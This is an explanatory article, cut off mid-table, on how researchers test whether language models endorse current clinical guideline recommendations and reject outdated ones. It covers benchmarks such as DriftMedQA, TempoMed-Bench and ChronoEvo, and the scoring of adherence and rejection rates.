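# Measuring whether language models follow current clinical recommendations and reject outdated ones

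## Why following new guidance and rejecting old guidance are measured separately

Doctors change their advice as evidence accumulates, but the old advice stays in print. Language models learn from text that includes medical writing from many years, so they can repeat a treatment target that specialists withdrew long ago. To test for this, researchers show a model a current recommendation and, in a separate question, an outdated version of it, and ask whether it endorses each. They report how often the model accepts the current advice and how often it rejects the outdated advice. Both figures are needed because doctors and models sometimes accept the new rule without rejecting the old one.

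### What a guideline contains

Clinical practice guidelines are documents from professional societies, government health bodies or international organisations that set out how clinicians should diagnose and treat a condition. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) note in *Position*, a paper on how developers train and test medical AI, that guidelines typically take years to write and sometimes run to hundreds of pages. Guidelines do not bind doctors, and departing from one is not in itself malpractice, although following one may protect a doctor against a malpractice claim.

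The basic unit of a guideline is the single recommendation, which usually has a population, an action, a threshold, a strength and an evidence grade. In the American Diabetes Association's *Executive Summary* (2008) of its yearly standards, one recommendation for hospitals is that clinicians should use intravenous insulin to keep critically ill patients' blood glucose as close to 110 mg/dl (6.1 mmol/l) as possible, and generally below 140 mg/dl. The word "should" marks it as stronger than a recommendation that clinicians "may consider" something. The evidence for the glucose target is graded A, while the requirement for a safe insulin protocol is graded E, for expert consensus.

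Guidelines are also revised at the level of individual recommendations. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (2012) divides the work into two stages: finding significant new evidence, then judging whether it warrants a change. One guideline can contain both valid and invalid recommendations, and the article's example, on congestive heart failure, has 37 recommendations. An expert committee at the American Diabetes Association updates the standards every year, or more often if needed, according to the association's *Diabetes Care in the Hospital* (2025). Guideline Central (2025) lists individual items that the December 2025 revision added to the hospital chapter, including a glucose range of 100 to 180 mg/dl around the time of surgery. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model "knows the 2026 guideline" rather than asking about one recommendation on one date.

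### What superseded advice can cost

The 2008 glucose target is a good example because it was respectable advice that turned out to be harmful. High blood glucose is common in intensive care and is associated with worse outcomes. In a 2001 trial of 1,548 patients in a surgical intensive care unit, 4.6% of those with a target of 80 to 110 mg/dl died in the unit, compared with 8.0% of those with a looser target. Moghissi, Korytkowski and colleagues (2009) report in *American Association of Clinical Endocrinologists and American Diabetes Association Consensus Statement* that American endocrinologists' organisations issued recommendations for hospital patients in 2004, generally endorsing tight control in critical care, and that the diabetes association added its own in 2005.

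The NICE-SUGAR Study Investigators (2009) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients*. They randomly assigned 6,104 adults in the intensive care units of 42 hospitals to a blood glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dl or to one of 180 or less. Within 90 days, 829 of 3,010 patients in the lower-target group had died (27.5%), compared with 751 of 3,012 in the higher-target group (24.9%). That is roughly one extra death for every 38 patients treated to the lower target. Severe hypoglycaemia, a blood glucose of 40 mg/dl or less, occurred in 6.8% of the lower-target group and 0.5% of the higher-target group.

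Staff in the trial knew which target each patient had, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of death ran from 1.02 to 1.28, so the true excess could be small. The investigators could not tell whether the low glucose, the extra insulin or something else did the harm, and they could not exclude a benefit for some patients. They nevertheless advised against the lower target. By June 2009 Moghissi and colleagues had written the reversal into a consensus statement, which recommended keeping glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dl once insulin has begun and not aiming below 110. The association's 2026 guidance, as summarised in NEJM Clinician's *An overview of Diabetes Care in the Hospital*, still recommends starting or intensifying treatment when repeated readings are 180 or above.

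Hospitals were slower than the committees to drop tight glucose control. Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, followed 353,464 patients in 113 American intensive care units from 2001 to 2012. Before the 2001 trial, 17.2% of admissions had tightly controlled glucose. After it, that share rose by a relative 1.7% a quarter. After NICE-SUGAR, the share did not change. Hypoglycaemia did drop at once, by a relative 22.4%, which suggests that some clinicians became more careful without giving up the target. The measure is crude because it uses each patient's most extreme reading on the first day, not the level the doctors were aiming for. Still, it shows that clinicians can take up a new practice and then fail to drop it when the evidence changes. A survey that covered only the uptake of new evidence would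 have missed that failure.

Glucose is not the only case. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials*, a 2023 review of intensive care research, covers 13 single-hospital trials that found a survival benefit, were cited in guidelines, and were later followed up by larger trials. Guideline writers based recommendations or suggestions on seven of the 13. They have since dropped two and kept the other five as suggestions, although the larger trials found no effect on mortality. A test therefore has to define "current" as what the latest version of a named guideline contains, which may differ from what the latest evidence supports.

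### How quickly recommendations go out of date

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Shekelle, Ortíz and Rhodes assessed 17 guidelines from a US government agency using survival analysis, the method medical statisticians use for time until death. At 3.6 years, 90% of the guidelines were still valid. About half were out of date after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6), the figure that most later work starts from. They proposed reassessing guidelines every three years, and *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* reports that most handbooks for guideline developers adopted that interval.

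A sample of 17 is small, but later estimates are similar. Guidelines from NICE, which writes them for England and Wales, had a median life of 60 months. Of 113 individual recommendations sampled from four Spanish national guidelines, 92% were still valid after one year and 78% after four.

Recommendations can change much faster. During the COVID-19 pandemic, NICE continuously reviewed its guidance on the disease. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) traced 1,182 of those recommendations between March 2020 and August 2022. The median lifespan was 739 days overall and 354 days for recommendations about interventions. This is an extreme case because the disease was new and under constant watch, and some of the updates were minor, with no substantial change in the evidence behind them.

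Anything from a reversal to a change of wording can make a recommendation out of date, but outright reversals look rare. In the Spanish sample, 25 recommendations needed updating, and new evidence changed the direction of only one. An update that keeps the direction may still change a threshold, narrow the population or strengthen the wording, and the old version will then look almost right. Telling the two versions apart is harder than remembering that an intensive care target proved dangerous.

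### Why a model may hold both versions

Every model has a training cutoff, a date after which no new text enters its training data. A model will lack any recommendation published later unless someone supplies it with the question. The cutoff explains why a model may lack new advice, but not why it would give old advice when the new advice was available to learn from.

Kaul and Khurshid found that many medical language models are trained on guidelines, usually alongside general web text. In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that models learn from documents of different periods without a reliable way to tell them apart by date, and so may treat old and new recommendations as equally valid. One of their examples is the NICE-SUGAR reversal, which also shows how a correction can add to the problem. The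 2009 consensus statement repeats the target of 80 to 110 mg/dl many times while arguing against it.

Old advice may also appear more often than new advice in the text that models are trained on. The organisation Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, which pool the evidence on medical questions, and updates many of them. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched for the titles of Cochrane reviews in Dolma, the openly published training text of a model called OLMo 2. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones, because older reviews have had longer to spread across the web.

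They also collected 512 questions on which Cochrane's verdict had changed, and asked eight models to label each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers. The researchers report that training for all eight models stopped in 2023 and that the vast majority of the newest verdicts came before then, so the cutoff cannot be the main cause of the outdated answers.

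The evidence for retained old knowledge is weaker than those percentages suggest. A model guessing at random among the three labels would pick the outdated one a third of the time. The most common outdated verdict was "not enough information" (237 of the 512), so a model that was merely cautious would often match it by accident. OLMo 2, the only model whose training text Vladika and colleagues could search, scored better against the newest verdicts than against the outdated ones, with 33.2 versus 29.3 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs to 100. Repetition in the training text is a plausible reason for outdated answers, but nobody has yet shown in this material that it causes them.

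### Four outcomes and two rates

A model that has learned the new recommendation may still retain the old one, so a test has to check for each separately. When the tester shows one version at a time and the model must endorse or reject it, the two answers can combine in four ways.

| Version shown | Model endorses it | Model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Correct | Error: refuses valid advice |
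| Outdated | Error: accepts invalid advice | Correct |

The *adherence rate*, calculated from the top row, is the share of the current recommendations shown that the model endorses. The *rejection rate*, calculated from the bottom row, is the share of the outdated recommendations shown that the model refuses to endorse. The two errors would harm patients differently. In the glucose case, a model that rejected the 140 to 180 range could leave high glucose untreated, while one that accepted the 2008 target would steer a doctor towards hypoglycaemia and, based on the NICE-SUGAR figures, more deaths.

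A model that says yes to everything would endorse all of 100 current recommendations, for an adherence rate of 100%, but it would also endorse their 100 outdated counterparts, for a rejection rate of zero. These rates would be reversed for a model that says no to everything. Either rate alone can therefore be perfect even when a model uses no medical knowledge. Pooling the 200 answers would give both models a score of 50% and hide which kind of error each one makes.

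Real models fall between these extremes, sometimes close to one of them. Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 4,290 short patient scenarios, half with a current recommendation on HIV or diabetes and half with an altered counterpart. OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the figures were 92% and 27.8%. Ministral-8B, a far smaller model, rejected the most altered recommendations, at 80%. These models date from 2024, and their scores are only of historical interest. Both rates are still worth keeping because the two models with the highest adherence were not the ones that rejected the most, so ranking by adherence alone would put a different model first than ranking by rejection alone.

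How to read the second column depends on where the "outdated" recommendations came from. A superseded recommendation is one that a guideline made and later changed or withdrew, like the glucose target of 2008. A pseudo-outdated recommendation, the kind that Wu and colleagues used, is a false "old" version that test writers create by altering current advice, and it may never have been official advice anywhere. GPT-4o was wrong to endorse six in ten of these, but it was not necessarily recalling old medical advice.

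## Building the pair: the current recommendation and its outdated counterpart

When a model endorses an outdated recommendation, how strongly this suggests that it remembers old advice depends largely on where the outdated text came from. Test designers can alter a current recommendation, look up what an earlier version of the guideline recommended, or ask the model for its own answer and treat that as the outdated one. Altering text takes little work and gives every recommendation a counterpart. Looking up old versions takes far more work and often turns up no counterpart, but a test needs them to show that a model has retained advice that was actually superseded.

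### Altering a current recommendation

Wu and colleagues built their test, DriftMedQA, from 195 recommendations in the HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. Of these, 129 concern infectious disease and 66 concern chronic disease. For each recommendation, they wrote a false counterpart by hand, using one of five kinds of edit that imitate common changes in guidelines.

| Kind of edit | Pairs | Example |
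|---|---|---|
| Clinical context (which patients the advice covers) | 22 | "adults aged <60 years" becomes "adults aged <70 years" |
| Diagnostic threshold | 42 | an HbA1c of 6.5% or more becomes 7.0% or more |
| Implementation (how clinicians deliver or monitor care) | 32 | "lifelong monitoring" becomes "short-term surveillance" |
| Recommendation intensity | 53 | "may consider" becomes "should recommend" |
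| Treatment modality | 46 | metformin becomes GLP-1 receptor agonists |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two to three months, and metformin and GLP-1 receptor agonists are treatments for diabetes. Wu and colleagues present each example as a change from one wording to another but don't state which wording is in the guideline. This matters for the drug example because GLP-1 receptor agonists are the newer class. If the guideline recommends metformin, the supposedly outdated version names the newer drug, and a model that judged by the age of the treatment would mistake it for the current recommendation.

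Qwen2.5-72B, one of the seven models later tested, wrote eleven patient scenarios for each version of a recommendation. One was neutral, and each of the other ten added a bias or a social circumstance, such as a patient who has already settled on a diagnosis. With 195 recommendations, two versions of each, and eleven scenarios per version, there are 4,290 items. The paper describes no review by clinicians of the altered recommendations or the scenarios, so it is uncertain whether the edited detail still determines the right answer when it appears in a scenario.

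One advantage of the method is that the two versions differ in one known respect. Another is that a newly invented falsehood is unlikely to be in any model's training text. The method suits tests of whether a model can tell a current recommendation from a similar but incorrect one. Such tests are useful because a doctor who misremembers an age limit may well use the wrong one when asking a model a question.

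An altered recommendation can't test whether a model has retained outdated medicine. Endorsing one shows only that the model failed to detect an error, which models readily do. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested leading models on MedCounterFact, a set of medical questions with false evidence attached. The models overwhelmingly accepted the evidence at face value, even when it was dangerous or implausible, and they could have done so without having learned any old guidelines.

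DriftMedQA's results also suggest that memories of superseded advice are not the only cause of errors. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues added the two most similar current recommendations to each scenario, and the correct one was among them 92% of the time. Two of the smaller models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, nevertheless became worse at rejecting the altered versions.

Rejections are just as hard to interpret. A model may reject an altered recommendation because it knows the current one and notices the mismatch, because the edit left a sentence that reads oddly (for example, with a new drug's name beside the old drug's dose), or because the model rejects most statements. It can reject the recommendation for any of these reasons without knowing that the guideline changed.

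Wu and colleagues worded this more carefully in the version of the paper published in November 2025. They renamed the benchmark ConflictMedQA, and their abstract now reports difficulty in rejecting "incorrect recommendations" instead of the May abstract's "outdated recommendations". The new wording better describes what the test measures.

### Comparing real versions of a guideline

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, contrast their use of real revisions with DriftMedQA's handmade outdated versions. They built their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, from PubMed Central, an archive of more than 7.5 million biomedical papers. A search for "guideline" in the title or article type found 23,195 papers, some of which were only reviews of guidelines. A language model then picked out the guidelines issued by professional societies and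 listed earlier guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic. The researchers also searched PubMed's lists of similar articles, and ended up with 3,411 guideline histories, each with a latest version and at least one earlier one.

A language model then compared the latest version with each earlier one and extracted the recommendations that had changed substantially. This was possible only where the archive held the full text. A second model graded each extracted pair, and the process yielded 721 differences.

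The grading rules require both recommendations to explicitly concern the same disease, patients and clinical decision. For example, an old rule on "complicated diverticulitis" does not match a new rule on draining a pelvic abscess, even though such an abscess is a complication of diverticulitis. A pair gets the lowest grade if the two versions describe their patients differently, and the middle grade if only the strength of the wording changed.

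One pair with the top grade comes from Spanish guidelines on rectal cancer. It concerns "watch-and-wait", which means monitoring patients instead of operating when examinations find no remaining tumour after the initial treatment. The 2021 guideline could not formally recommend this and reserved it for trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 guideline recommends presenting it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response. The recommendation changed in an important way, but the versions overlap because a doctor could have offered watch-and-wait to a carefully selected patient under either guideline.

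In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built a second benchmark, ChronoEvo, from the same 3,411 histories. Two documents in a history may not be successive versions of one guideline, so they had OpenAI's GPT-5 look for positive evidence that the later document updated or replaced the earlier one. This check and further cleaning left 1,266 guideline revisions, but they could obtain usable full text of both versions for only 379.

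GPT-5 extracted 1,849 candidate changes to individual recommendations from those 379 revisions. In a separate pass, it checked each candidate against five criteria:

- The earlier guideline supports the stated old recommendation.
- The later guideline supports the stated new recommendation.
- The two recommendations concern the same or a directly comparable clinical matter.
- The recommendation meaningfully changed between versions.
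- The change is clinically substantive, and more than a rewording or clarification.

A candidate had to meet all five, with a confidence of at least 0.80. This removed 140 candidates and left 1,709 changes from 308 of the revisions. The same model extracted and checked the candidates, which weakens the low failure rate (under 8%) as evidence of quality. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the two stages could share biases. Two physicians later assessed 300 model answers, but no expert reviewed every change. GPT-5 read only the first 120,000 characters of each document, so it would have missed changes towards the end of the longest guidelines.

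ChronoEvo sorts its changes into 12 kinds. The largest group by far consists of 541 additions, which are recommendations that the earlier guideline did not contain. The others are:

- diagnostic changes (177)
- procedural changes (164)
- changes of dose or schedule (152)
- changes of strength or certainty (149)
- changes of threshold (116)
- expansions of the patient group (104)
- changes to monitoring (76)
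- removals (75)
- replacements (73)
- restrictions of the patient group (65)
- other changes (17)

A recommendation pair needs an old version for the model to reject and a new one for it to endorse, so recommendations that were simply added or removed can't supply one. These make up 616 of the 1,709 changes (36%), and a yes-or-no test built from real revisions would have to leave them out. ChronoEvo can still use them because it asks models to write out a recommendation instead of judging each version.

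The counts also suggest that DriftMedQA's mix of edits is unlike the mix of real changes. Changes of strength make up 27% of DriftMedQA's pairs but 14% of ChronoEvo's changes, excluding additions and removals. Threshold changes make up 22% and 11%, respectively. The categories do not match exactly, and guidelines on HIV and diabetes may change differently from guidelines in general. Even so, an average over DriftMedQA's pairs should not be treated as a measure of performance on a typical guideline update.

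The two benchmarks built from real revisions also use different definitions of a change. Guan and colleagues told their model to leave out cases where the earlier guideline merely lacked specific guidance, and they gave the lowest grade to pairs with different patient groups. Zeng and colleagues kept 169 changes to the patient group and 541 additions. This probably helps explain why Guan and colleagues ended up with 721 items and Zeng and colleagues with 1,709.

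Collecting real versions takes this work, but the outdated recommendation in each pair was once official advice, so a model that prefers it could be drawing on something it learned. However, the training text may also include the published guidelines and articles explaining what changed in them, so a model may be able to recite a revision without being able to apply it. An incomplete archive may also lack the newest guidelines. Some "up-to-date" versions in TempoMed-Bench date from as early as 2008, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their guideline histories are incomplete.

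### Smaller tests built on known revisions

Some researchers have avoided the large-scale search by choosing a revision they already knew about. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* compares version 5.0.0 (25 August 2021) of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline with version 11.0.0 (26 June 2023). The researchers extracted the differences and automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions from them. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data extended past June 2023, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, whose training data ended before then, did significantly worse.

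The study attributes the gap to the models' training cutoffs, not their size. Exact dates on both versions make that reasonable to test, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B are also weaker models in general. Questions on COVID-19 recommendations that stayed the same between the two versions would help separate the explanations. If only the cutoff mattered, the older models should do about as well as the newer ones on those questions.

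Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*, controlled for the training cutoff by testing GPT-4 within days of a guideline change. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a new guideline on chronic hepatitis B on 29 March 2024, replacing the one from 2015. The researchers tested GPT-4 on 3 and 4 April, too soon for the new text to have been in its training data. A doctor with a focus on liver disease wrote five patient cases on points where the two guidelines differ, and two specialists reviewed them. GPT-4 answered each case first without the new guideline and then with the full document attached.

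Seven physicians judged whether GPT-4's answers agreed with the 2024 guideline. On average, they found agreement in 51% of cases without the document and 91% with it. The sample is tiny, and the physicians' agreement with one another was only fair (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). GPT-4 had not learned the 2024 guideline, so the 51% agreement without the document must have had another source, perhaps other guidelines, general medical reasoning or answers vague enough to pass. A model can therefore endorse a current recommendation without having learned the revision.

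Even when a doctor picks real revisions for a test, some have no clear outdated counterpart. In two of these five cases, the 2015 guideline had no old rule that a tester could show to a model. It made no recommendation for pregnant women in places without the relevant blood tests, and it listed rapid viral DNA tests at the point of care only as a research gap. Siepmann and colleagues report that GPT-4 without the document mostly kept to the 2015 guideline, but in these two cases there was no 2015 recommendation to follow.

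The study of Cochrane reviews by Vladika and colleagues compares a model's single answer with an older and a newer verdict, so it needs no pairs of statements. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 16,501 questions and verdicts from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews. The 512 items with changed verdicts come from the 1,535 research questions that had more than one review. Two annotators, one a physician, checked a random 100 items from the full set and found 92% of the verdicts correct. They then checked all 512 changed verdicts by hand and corrected any errors.

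Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the new ones, but the largest of those gaps was only 4.8 points of F1. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher against the new verdicts. Each model gives one verdict per question, so the scores cannot show whether it would endorse both versions, and there is no separate rejection rate.

A verdict on evidence also differs from a recommendation. One question is whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The verdict was "not enough information" in 2011 and "supported" in 2019. The earlier reviewers called for larger trials, which is different from advising doctors against the treatment. A model that repeats the 2011 verdict is out of date on the evidence, but it has not endorsed a superseded recommendation.

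### Asking the model for its own outdated answer

The outdated recommendation can also come from a model's own answers. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) used this method to produce training data in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They took current recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, and asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, whether each was correct. When it rejected one, they asked it to recommend an alternative and explain the difference. The alternative became the "old" side of the pair. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned the pairs into training questions based on 2,530 patient cases.

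This is an efficient way to find what a particular model gets wrong, which is what matters for training. Huang and colleagues state that the alternative need not come from any historical guideline, but they call it the "outdated standard" in their instructions to Gemini. A training question may therefore present the small model's own mistake as former medical practice. Clinical reviewers checked a 10% sample of the questions, and 94.8% of those passed the final audit. The reviewers assessed whether the alternatives were clinically meaningful, which does not establish that any guideline ever contained them.

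The method would work badly as a test. It keeps only the recommendations the model rejected, so the model's adherence rate on them would be close to zero by construction. A second model would make different mistakes and get a different set of pairs, so the two models' scores would not be comparable. Huang and colleagues instead evaluate their trained models on separate material, including SEER-Bench, a set of cancer-staging cases they built from American registry data.

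### Checking that the altered version is wrong

An altered recommendation is useful only if rejecting it is the right answer. Wu and colleagues describe their altered versions as mutually exclusive with the current ones, but two of their examples show how this can fail.

Suppose an edit changes a guideline's advice on a drug from "may consider" to "should recommend". The altered version is false as a statement of what the guideline contains. But if the question is whether the drug is appropriate for the patient in the scenario, "yes" can be a fair answer to both versions, because a doctor who follows the altered one does something the guideline allows. The opposite edit is more serious, because replacing "should" with "may consider" lets a doctor withhold a treatment that the guideline recommends.

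Wu and colleagues put a change from "not recommended" to "recommended", which is a plain contradiction, in the same category, so their 53 pairs on recommendation intensity mix contradictions with differences of emphasis. Other teams have treated changes of strength more cautiously. The middle grade in TempoMed-Bench is one example, and Huang and colleagues instructed their model to ignore differences such as "should" versus "must". Zeng and colleagues kept changes of strength but put them in a separate category. This seems the best choice because guidelines do change in this way and readers can examine those changes on their own.

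Changing the age limit alters the advice for only some patients. If the current recommendation covers adults under 60 and the altered one covers adults under 70, they lead to different advice only for patients aged 60 to 69. A scenario about a patient of 45, to whom both apply, or 75, to whom neither applies, cannot test whether the model knows the limit. Even at 65 the altered version may not be wrong, because a guideline that recommends a treatment below 60 may leave the decision to the doctor above that age rather than advise against it.

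The remedy is to choose a patient to whom only one version applies. One of the hepatitis B cases is a good example. The 2015 guideline recommended treatment when viral DNA in the blood exceeded 20,000 international units per millilitre (IU/mL) and the liver enzyme ALT was raised. The 2024 guideline lowered the DNA threshold to 2,000 IU/mL. Siepmann and colleagues described a 36-year-old man with a level of 3,000 IU/mL and raised ALT, who qualifies for treatment only under the 2024 guideline.

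Another risk is that an invented version may turn out to be real. With the same threshold, a test writer who changed 2,000 to 20,000 in the 2024 guideline would reproduce the 2015 rule by accident. An alteration can also match current advice elsewhere. The Korean Society for the Study of Obesity sets its criterion for adult obesity at a body mass index of 25, so lowering another country's threshold to 25 would produce a recommendation that is false for that country's guideline but correct in Korea. Test writers cannot tell how many of their outdated recommendations are invented unless they compare each alteration with earlier versions of the guideline and with other bodies' guidelines.

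These problems also affect any measure of self-contradiction. If both versions are acceptable for the patient, a model that endorses both has not contradicted itself, but the scoring will record a conflict. Clinicians could catch most such pairs before the test by checking whether each altered version would lead to different care for this patient and whether the named guideline rules that care out.

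### A four-item control set

To distinguish between a model remembering old advice and failing to spot an error, a test can show it four versions of a recommendation instead of two: the current text, a paraphrase of it, the superseded version, and an altered version that no guideline body ever issued. The hepatitis B threshold is a good candidate because the current and superseded versions are both known.

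The 2015 guideline covered only adults, while the 2024 one also covers adolescents, so the items should be about adults. The 2024 guideline also recommends treating patients with significant liver scarring regardless of their viral DNA level, so the items should exclude patients who qualify for treatment on other grounds.

Quoting the old rule as it stands would not work either. Anyone with a level above 20,000 is also above 2,000, so the statement that WHO recommends treatment above 20,000 is still true under the new guideline. The items have to state where treatment starts. For an adult with chronic hepatitis B, raised ALT and no other reason for treatment, the model would say whether each of these statements matches the current WHO guideline:

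| Item | Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Current text (shortened) | Treatment is recommended only if viral DNA is above 2,000 IU/mL. | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Patients qualify for treatment once viral DNA passes 2,000 IU/mL, and not before. | Yes |
| Superseded version | Treatment is recommended only if viral DNA is above 20,000 IU/mL. | No |
| Never-issued alteration | Treatment is recommended only if viral DNA is above 30,000 IU/mL. | No |

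The invented figure, 30,000, is deliberately close to the superseded one, 20,000. A model that has learned the current threshold only roughly should be about equally likely to accept either. If it accepts 20,000 and rejects 30,000, its training data probably included the old rule. Before using the invented figure, test designers would have to confirm that no other guideline sets the threshold at 30,000.

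Four yes-or-no answers can combine in 16 ways. These are the most informative:

| Current | Paraphrase | Superseded | Never issued | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | No | The model knows the current threshold. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | It has kept the old threshold alongside the new one. |
| No | No | Yes | No | It knows only the old threshold. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | It has learned that 20,000 is out of date but is unsure of the new figure. |
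| Yes | No | No | No | It recognises the guideline's wording but not the rule. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | It tends to agree, or cannot tell the figures apart. |
| No | No | No | No | It tends to refuse, or does not know the threshold. |

The table shows what a test with only two items would miss. If the test pairs the current text with the never-issued alteration, as DriftMedQA's pairs may, a model that has kept the old threshold alongside the new one answers "yes" and "no" and gets full marks, just as a model that knows only the new one does. If the test pairs the current text with the superseded version, a model that has kept the old threshold answers "yes" to both, and so does a model that agrees with everything. Distinguishing all these models requires both the superseded version and the never-issued one. TempoMed-Bench has a similar control, since each of its multiple-choice questions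 offers two invented answers beside the current and superseded ones.

One set is weak evidence, because a model answering at random would produce any given pattern one time in 16. It is more useful to compare acceptance rates across many recommendations. If a model accepts 60 of the superseded versions and 55 of the invented ones across 100 such sets, retained old advice could explain only the excess of five, and the main problem is that the model accepts false statements in general. If it accepts 60 superseded versions and 15 invented ones, the excess is 45, and retained old advice is a much better explanation.

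Even a large excess would leave some doubt, because a superseded recommendation was once the considered view of experts and may sound more sensible than an invented one to a model that has read neither. To reduce this problem, clinicians could rate how plausible each version sounds without knowing which is which, and the test's designers could then pair versions with similar ratings. A model whose training ended before March 2024 offers a further check. It cannot have learned the new hepatitis B threshold from the guideline, so if it knows the subject at all, it should tend to accept 20,000 and reject the other figures. If it accepts 30,000 just as often, the set is not measuring memory of the old rule.

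## Scoring yes-or-no tests, and the effect of a tendency to agree

A yes-or-no test records only whether the model accepted or rejected each piece of advice, so the score depends on the model's tendency to agree as well as its medical knowledge. On DriftMedQA, this tendency largely determines which models score highest on following current recommendations and which score highest on rejecting outdated ones.

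### From 195 pairs to 4,290 patient scenarios

Wu and colleagues scored models on patient scenarios rather than on the bare recommendations. Qwen2.5-72B had written eleven scenarios for each version of a recommendation, and the model under test endorsed or rejected the advice in each one. One of the eleven is neutral. Six add a habit of thought that can distort a clinical decision: self-diagnosis, recency (giving recent cases too much weight), confirmation, frequency, status quo and false consensus (assuming that everyone agrees). The other four add a cultural, socioeconomic, racial or ethnic, or geographic circumstance. "Endorse" is the right answer for exactly half of the 4,290 scenarios.

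The settings make the test more realistic, but some may also push a model towards one answer. For example, a patient who is sure of a diagnosis can encourage the model to agree, whether the advice is current or altered. Comparing scores on the 390 neutral scenarios with scores on the other 3,900 would show how large this effect is, but the May 2025 paper breaks down its baseline scores by kind of edit, not by setting.

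Qwen2.5-72B both wrote the scenarios and took the test, which may have affected its score. When it wrote a scenario around an altered recommendation, it presumably made the advice fit the patient, and it may have been more likely to accept that advice later because the wording was its own. Either its tendency to agree or its authorship could explain why its rejection rate is the lowest that Wu and colleagues report. Scenarios from another writer, such as a clinician or an unrelated model, would help to separate these explanations.

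Qwen2.5-72B also wrote each scenario from one version of a recommendation, so the two scenarios in a pair may differ in more than the edited detail. For example, one may have an older patient or a more persuasive story. These differences matter little for the adherence and rejection rates, which average over thousands of scenarios, but they matter more for any score that compares the two answers within a pair.

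### How the four scores are calculated

DriftMedQA has 2,145 scenarios with current advice and 2,145 with altered advice, and Wu and colleagues calculate four scores from the answers.

| Score | Symbol in DriftMedQA | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | ECDA_adh | current scenarios endorsed ÷ 2,145 |
| Rejection rate | ECDA_rej | altered scenarios rejected ÷ 2,145 |
| Balanced score | ECDA_all | (adherence rate + rejection rate) ÷ 2 |
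| Conflict ratio | IKCR | pairs with both versions endorsed ÷ pairs with at least one version endorsed |

The conflict ratio is the only one of the four measures calculated from pairs. It is the number of pairs in which a model endorses both versions, divided by the number in which it endorses at least one. Suppose a model endorses both versions in 30 pairs, only the current version in 40, only the altered version in 10, and neither in 20. Its conflict ratio is 30 ÷ 80, or 0.375, because the 20 pairs in which it endorses neither are excluded. The paper's formula has no symbol for the eleven settings, but pairs are probably counted separately in each setting, for a total of 2,145.

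Wu and colleagues print some of the baseline scores and show the others only on charts.

| Model | Adherence | Rejection | Balanced | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.395 | 0.65 | chart only |
| Llama-3.3-70B | chart only | chart only | 0.61 | chart only |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 0.278 | 0.60 | chart only |
| Llama-3-8B | chart only | 0.63 | chart only | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2-27B | chart only | 0.68 | chart only | 0.39 |
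| Ministral-8B | chart only | 0.80 | chart only | 0.34 |

The seventh model, Qwen2.5-7B, came third on adherence. (The paper's list of models names Mixtral-8x7B where the results name Ministral-8B, which is presumably a slip.)

Ministral-8B has the highest rejection rate, 0.80, and the lowest conflict ratio. Its adherence rate is missing from the printed figures, but we can work out an upper limit from the balanced scores. Qwen2.5-72B had the third-best balanced score, 0.60, and Ministral-8B's can have been no higher. A balanced score of 0.60 means that the adherence and rejection rates add up to 1.20, so Ministral-8B's adherence rate is at most 0.40, or 0.41 allowing for rounding.

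The other published figures are consistent with this. Ministral-8B is not among the top three models on adherence. Its conflict ratio alone would allow an adherence rate of up to about 0.59, because it endorsed only 20% of the altered versions and so cannot have endorsed both versions in more than 20% of pairs. The ranking on the balanced score gives a tighter limit, which means that Ministral-8B, the best model at rejecting altered advice, also rejected at least six in ten current recommendations.

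### What a model can earn without any medical knowledge

For comparison, a model that ignores the scenarios and always gives the same answer gets a balanced score of 0.5, whether that answer is yes or no. If it always says yes, it endorses both versions of every pair, so its conflict ratio is 1, the worst possible. The ratio for a model that always says no is 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

Now suppose the model says yes at random with probability *p*, independently each time. It endorses both versions of a pair with probability *p*² and neither with probability (1 − *p*)², so it endorses at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)², which equals *p*(2 − *p*). Dividing *p*² by this gives an expected conflict ratio of *p* ÷ (2 − *p*).

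| How the model answers | Adherence | Rejection | Balanced | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
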